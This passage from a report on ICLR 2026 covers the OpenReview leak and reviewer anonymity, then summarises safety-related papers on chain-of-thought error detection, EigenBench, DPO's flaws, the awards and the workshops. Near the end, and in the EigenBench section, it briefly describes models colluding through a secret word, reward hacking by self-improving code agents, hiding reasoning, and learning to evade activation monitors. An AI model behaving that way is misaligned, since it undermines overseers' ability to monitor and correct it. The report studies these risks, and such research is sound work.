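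The leak also drew attention to how small OpenReview's staff is. *A Message from AI Research Leaders* (Pineau, Precup and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview handled over 278,000 submissions for more than 1,300 conferences and workshops in 2025, with less than a third of arXiv's staff. Its signatories, including Bengio, together pledged $1 million. NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* (2025) announced another $500,000. In ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025), the organisers announced that they had doubled their own donation to pay for more staff, better security audits and a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws.

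Moving to a different platform would not necessarily have helped. On 16 January 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP, another peer-review system, and downloaded about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026, a computer security conference. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) reports that the attacker could not see the names of authors or reviewers.

### Should careless reviewers stay anonymous?

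Some people on social media treated the leak as overdue karma for bad reviews. Atoms describes a more serious proposal by the researcher Jiaxuan You. Reviewers who did the job in good faith could stay anonymous, but persistently irresponsible ones would lose their anonymity once the program committee confirmed the problem. Jiaxuan You argued that ICLR already holds authors to account by publishing rejected papers under their names, while reviewers can be careless without risking their reputations.

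The case for naming irresponsible reviewers has some merit, particularly when a fifth of reviews appear to come from a chatbot. But the threats and bribes that followed the leak are a strong argument against naming anyone. A reviewer officially named as irresponsible would be an obvious target for authors whose papers they had rejected. Honest reviewers might also go easy on weak papers, for fear that an angry author would report them as irresponsible.

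Organisers already know who the reviewers are, so they can punish them without naming them publicly. ICLR removes people from its reviewer pool if they repeatedly write poor reviews. ICML went further and rejected the papers of reviewers it caught breaking its LLM rules. These papers made up about 2% of all its submissions, according to The Transmitter. For most researchers, having a paper rejected is a heavier penalty than embarrassment, and it doesn't expose them to harassment. However, an author who reports a terrible review may never find out whether the organisers acted on it.

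Others responded to the leak by calling for fully open review, with authors' names visible as well. This would probably help well-known researchers and disadvantage everyone else. Zhao and colleagues gave five AI models the same 600 papers and varied only the description of the author, from a little-published researcher to a famous one. Four of the models raised their scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points for the famous author. Human reviewers may react differently, but reputation was also linked to scores in the real ICLR 2026 reviews, most strongly near the borderline, where a small advantage can decide whether a paper is accepted.

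Reviewers may have reason to worry about being identified even if OpenReview never leaks again. Wang and Luo (2026) found in *ECHO* that the texts conferences routinely publish can be enough to narrow down who wrote an anonymous review.

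## Alignment, safety and interpretability research in Rio

All the accepted papers had been through the score reset, and ICLR chose 224 of them for talks, called orals. Three of the orals address problems that matter for AI safety: why a model's reasoning goes wrong, how to measure its values, and how to train it on people's preferences. These three papers belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend.

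### Finding errors inside the model

Language models often work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Checking this text can reveal a wrong step, but not why the model got it wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for mistakes in the computation behind each step. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, where most of them work.

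Much of the computation in such a model happens in blocks called MLPs, whose internal values are hard for people to interpret. For each block, the researchers trained a substitute called a transcoder, which approximates the block's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents, such as multiplication.

For each reasoning step, the researchers traced backwards from the model's output to see which features and words had influenced it, and how strongly. This produced an attribution graph, a sort of wiring diagram for that step. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to tell right steps from wrong ones using only these statistics.

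They tested it on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. A program labelled the steps in the first two. A larger Llama model labelled the GSM8K steps, and the researchers checked many of them by hand. The table gives the chance that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
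|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten existing methods | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Graph classifier trained on logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Graph classifier trained on arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Graph classifier trained on GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Graph classifier trained on all three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

The classifier beat every existing method when it was trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on, but it is still far from a usable monitor. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. The researchers also acknowledge that the method needs too much computation for practical use.

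It also transferred badly between kinds of problem. A classifier trained on logic did worse than guessing on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K did worse than guessing on logic. Training on all three kinds of problem fixed most of this, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it apparently needs labelled examples of each. That is a problem for safety, where people worry most about failures nobody has seen yet.

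The researchers also tried to repair errors. When the model was asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and got 105. The classifier flagged the bad step, and the graph pointed to a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

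This is decent evidence that the multiplication feature helped cause that mistake. It is weaker evidence for the classifier, since switching off multiplication would probably stop a model from multiplying regardless of the rest of the graph. Two repairs are also too few to show how often the technique works or how often it would break a correct step. The graphs describe a model with substitute parts, which only approximates the original.

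### Having models judge each other

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge each other's answers on qualities a program can't check, such as kindness. The judge sees a question, two models' answers and a "constitution", a written list of criteria such as compassion and generosity. It isn't told which models wrote the answers, and those models don't see the criteria.

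In an example from Chang and colleagues' talk, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 4 answered a question about how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that humans would trip over their own shoelaces. Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge, found this cynical and chose Grok 4's answer as more compassionate.

Each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, and if it contradicts itself, the comparison counts as a tie. A statistical model then turns a judge's choices into shares of trust that add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three models:

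| | Trust in model 1 | Trust in model 2 | Trust in model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 as judge | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 as judge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 as judge | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If all judges counted equally, the models' scores would be the column averages, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. But Chang and colleagues assume that a kinder model is also a better judge of kindness, so they give more weight to judges with higher scores. This changes the scores, which changes the weights, so they repeat the calculation until both stop changing.

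The stable weights are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. For model 1, for instance, 4/9 × 0.5 + 3/9 × 0.4 + 2/9 × 0.4 is again 4/9. Chang and colleagues convert the weights to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, which gives 1550, 1500 and 1430. The weighting makes little difference here because the judges mostly agree.

The assumption that models with a trait are better at judging it is reasonable for kindness but not for every trait. Chang and colleagues themselves doubt that it holds for plainspokenness.

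A ranking of eight models on kindness, based on about 30,000 comparisons, put Gemini 2.5 Pro first with a score of 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435. The models' ratings of their own kindness produced a different order. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but came sixth in the comparisons, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score and came third.

Seven volunteers, including some of the paper's authors, also judged the answers. The average distance between two people's trust scores was 0.3133, and between a person's and a model's it was 0.3130. Chang and colleagues conclude that models approximate people's judgements about as well as people approximate each other's. However, their formula for the distance between people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros the figure is about 0.37, which would mean the models' scores are closer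 to people's than people's are to each other's. But each person made only about 400 judgements, and the resulting noise makes people seem to disagree with each other more than they do. The comparison is also rough because it included only seven people.

In a test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, fifteen models judged each other's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their true scores. Most of the mistakes were among the stronger models, and the model with the third-best true score came eighth.

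It is unclear how much this result tells us about values. Models that make different mistakes can find the truth by consensus, because the right answer is what they have in common. But they may well make the same mistakes about values, because they learned from similar text and human feedback. If they all mistake flattery for kindness, the most flattering model will score highest and its judgements will count most. EigenBench can show how a group of models interprets a constitution, but not whether the interpretation is right or the constitution is good. Chang and colleagues can add human judgements, which would help with the question of interpretation.

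Models could also collude. In one test, Chang and colleagues told some models to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The colluding models' scores rose quickly as more models colluded, though they didn't always follow the instruction. Chang and colleagues expect that models that followed it more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

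EigenBench also measures average behaviour, and a model that is kind on average can still occasionally do something terrible. *LitmusValues*, another ICLR paper, addresses this concern more directly. Chiu et al. (2026) infer a model's priorities from its choices in dilemmas and find that these priorities help predict risky behaviour on a separate test.

A more modest use for EigenBench is to check whether training worked. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to be loving scored 1573, compared with 1426 for the original. The original did just as well, at 1579, when it was instructed to be loving.

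### When training on preferences backfires

Part of that training used direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to teach a model from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. It first fits a reward function that scores preferred answers higher, and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its starting point. DPO skips the separate reward function, which makes it much cheaper. For each pair of answers, it minimises this loss:

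−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

π(w) and π(l) are the model's current probabilities of giving the preferred and the rejected answer, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. DPO in effect uses β log(π/π₀) as an answer's reward, so an answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

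Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the same result as two-stage RLHF if the model can set the probability of every answer independently. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then make a model worse than it was before training.

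Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. B is the best answer, so training should lower θ.

Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People usually prefer A, and the model can only make A more likely than C by raising θ, which makes B less likely. If β is 10, θ rises to about 0.1. A's probability goes from 33.3% to 36.7% and B's falls to 30.1%, so A becomes more likely than B even though people prefer B. The model's average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. Two-stage RLHF would have lowered θ to about −0.05.

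More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons. The result depends on how common each kind of comparison is. If all three are equally common, DPO lowers θ as it should. It goes wrong only when comparisons of A with C outnumber each of the other kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1. Real data are probably that lopsided in places, because people compare only a few of the countless answers a model could give to a prompt. But the example doesn't show how often this does serious damage in practice.

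Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty keeps these numbers from supplying any part of the reward that RLHF would use to change the model. In the example, A and B must have the same added number. The added numbers can then account for people preferring A to C without any change in θ, but only a lower θ can account for their preferring B to A.

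The repair did well in tests on three small models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general set of preferences and then gave it MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered its score from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. AuxDPO beat the other methods in almost every comparison, though IPO did better in one test of a 1-billion-parameter model. The main experiments don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't test whether AuxDPO matches it on real models, as the theory predicts.

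Another known fault of DPO is that it can make the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely still. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano et al., 2026) proposes a different loss to prevent this and reports that it performs competitively with DPO.

### The awards

None of these three papers won an award. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee chose the winners. It started from 20 papers that area chairs had flagged and 17 with very high review scores, with one paper on both lists. The 12 committee members consulted experts on each paper, cut the 36 candidates to five and voted. They could see the authors' names, although one member suggested hiding them.

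ICLR 2026 named two Outstanding Papers. One, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can express some patterns far more compactly than standard alternatives. As a result, even simple properties of a transformer can be practically impossible to verify, which makes mathematical guarantees of safety harder to obtain. *The Polar Express*, which presents a faster method for a calculation used in training, received an honourable mention.

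The other Outstanding Paper, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, matters more to ordinary users. People often explain what they want bit by bit, while most tests give a model the whole task at once. Laban and colleagues simulated over 200,000 conversations to compare the two. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best answers were nearly as good, but the models became much less reliable. They tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then stick to it.

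All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Kamath and colleagues discussed this and decided that the conclusions still held for the newest models. Later work partly supports them. In May, *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reported that even frontier models still had the problem, but that it could be reduced by training models to respond to information spread over several messages as they would to the same information in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

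*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to models misreading what users want, and argues that bigger models alone won't fix it. It proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the second model isn't necessary. The weakness seems to come largely from how developers train models, so the 39% figure may be well out of date for late-2026 models.

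### The workshops

The last two days of the conference, 26 and 27 April, were for workshops, where researchers discuss newer and often unfinished work. ICLR accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals.

*Agents in the Wild* dealt with AI systems that act on their own and can make irreversible decisions. Its organisers wanted to develop theories and methods for deploying such systems safely. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* was about how to build models that are interpretable and robust from the start, rather than patching them later. It listed 20 spotlight talks and 124 posters (ICLR, 2026). One poster, *The Rogue Scalpel*, reported that steering a model by changing its internal activity can compromise its safety, which is a reason for caution about repairs like the one to the multiplication feature.

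*Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* started from the view that older definitions of fairness no longer suffice. Researchers developed most of them for systems that make predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan. The organisers asked whose interests count when developers align a model or let it act for people. Gopalan and colleagues' example gives some reason to ask this, since the choice of which answers to compare can determine which preferences a model follows.

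*Representational Alignment* is about how similar the internal representations of two systems are, whether these are neural networks or brains. If two networks both represent a dog as close to a wolf and far from a car, their representations are aligned in this respect. Alignment in this sense doesn't make a model safe, since a helpful model and a malicious one could represent the world in almost the same way. The organisers wanted to find out how such similarities affect behaviour and to use them to control neural activity. They call the topic a rapidly growing area and counted 688 ICLR submissions on it in 2026, up from 443 the year before. ICLR as a whole grew faster, so the topic's share of submissions fell from 3.8% to 3.5%.

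The workshop on *AI with Recursive Self-Improvement* covered systems that rewrite their own code or prompts, or produce their own training data. Its organisers wanted methods that demonstrably improve such systems. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers, including 4 orals and 21 spotlights. In one poster, simple baselines could compete with code evolution, in which a model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best ones. Only a handful of the titles concern safety, although the technology could make AI systems change faster than people can check them. One of these papers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, is about systems that learn to game their own tests.

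*Latent & Implicit Thinking* may have the most direct consequences for oversight. Its organisers argued that writing out a chain of thought is neither the only way for a model to reason nor the most efficient. They wanted to advance models that reason in their internal numerical states rather than in text. This could make models faster and cheaper to run, but it would remove the written reasoning that people currently use to monitor them.

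Models are already moving in this direction. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models solve more and more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace monitoring written reasoning.

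Reading a model's internals is an obvious candidate for monitoring silent reasoning, but the method of Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues isn't ready for this. It was trained on written steps labelled right or wrong, and a model that reasons silently doesn't write any. Models may also learn to evade such monitoring. *Neural Chameleons*, another poster at the workshop on trustworthy AI, reported that language models can learn to do this even against monitors they did not encounter in training.
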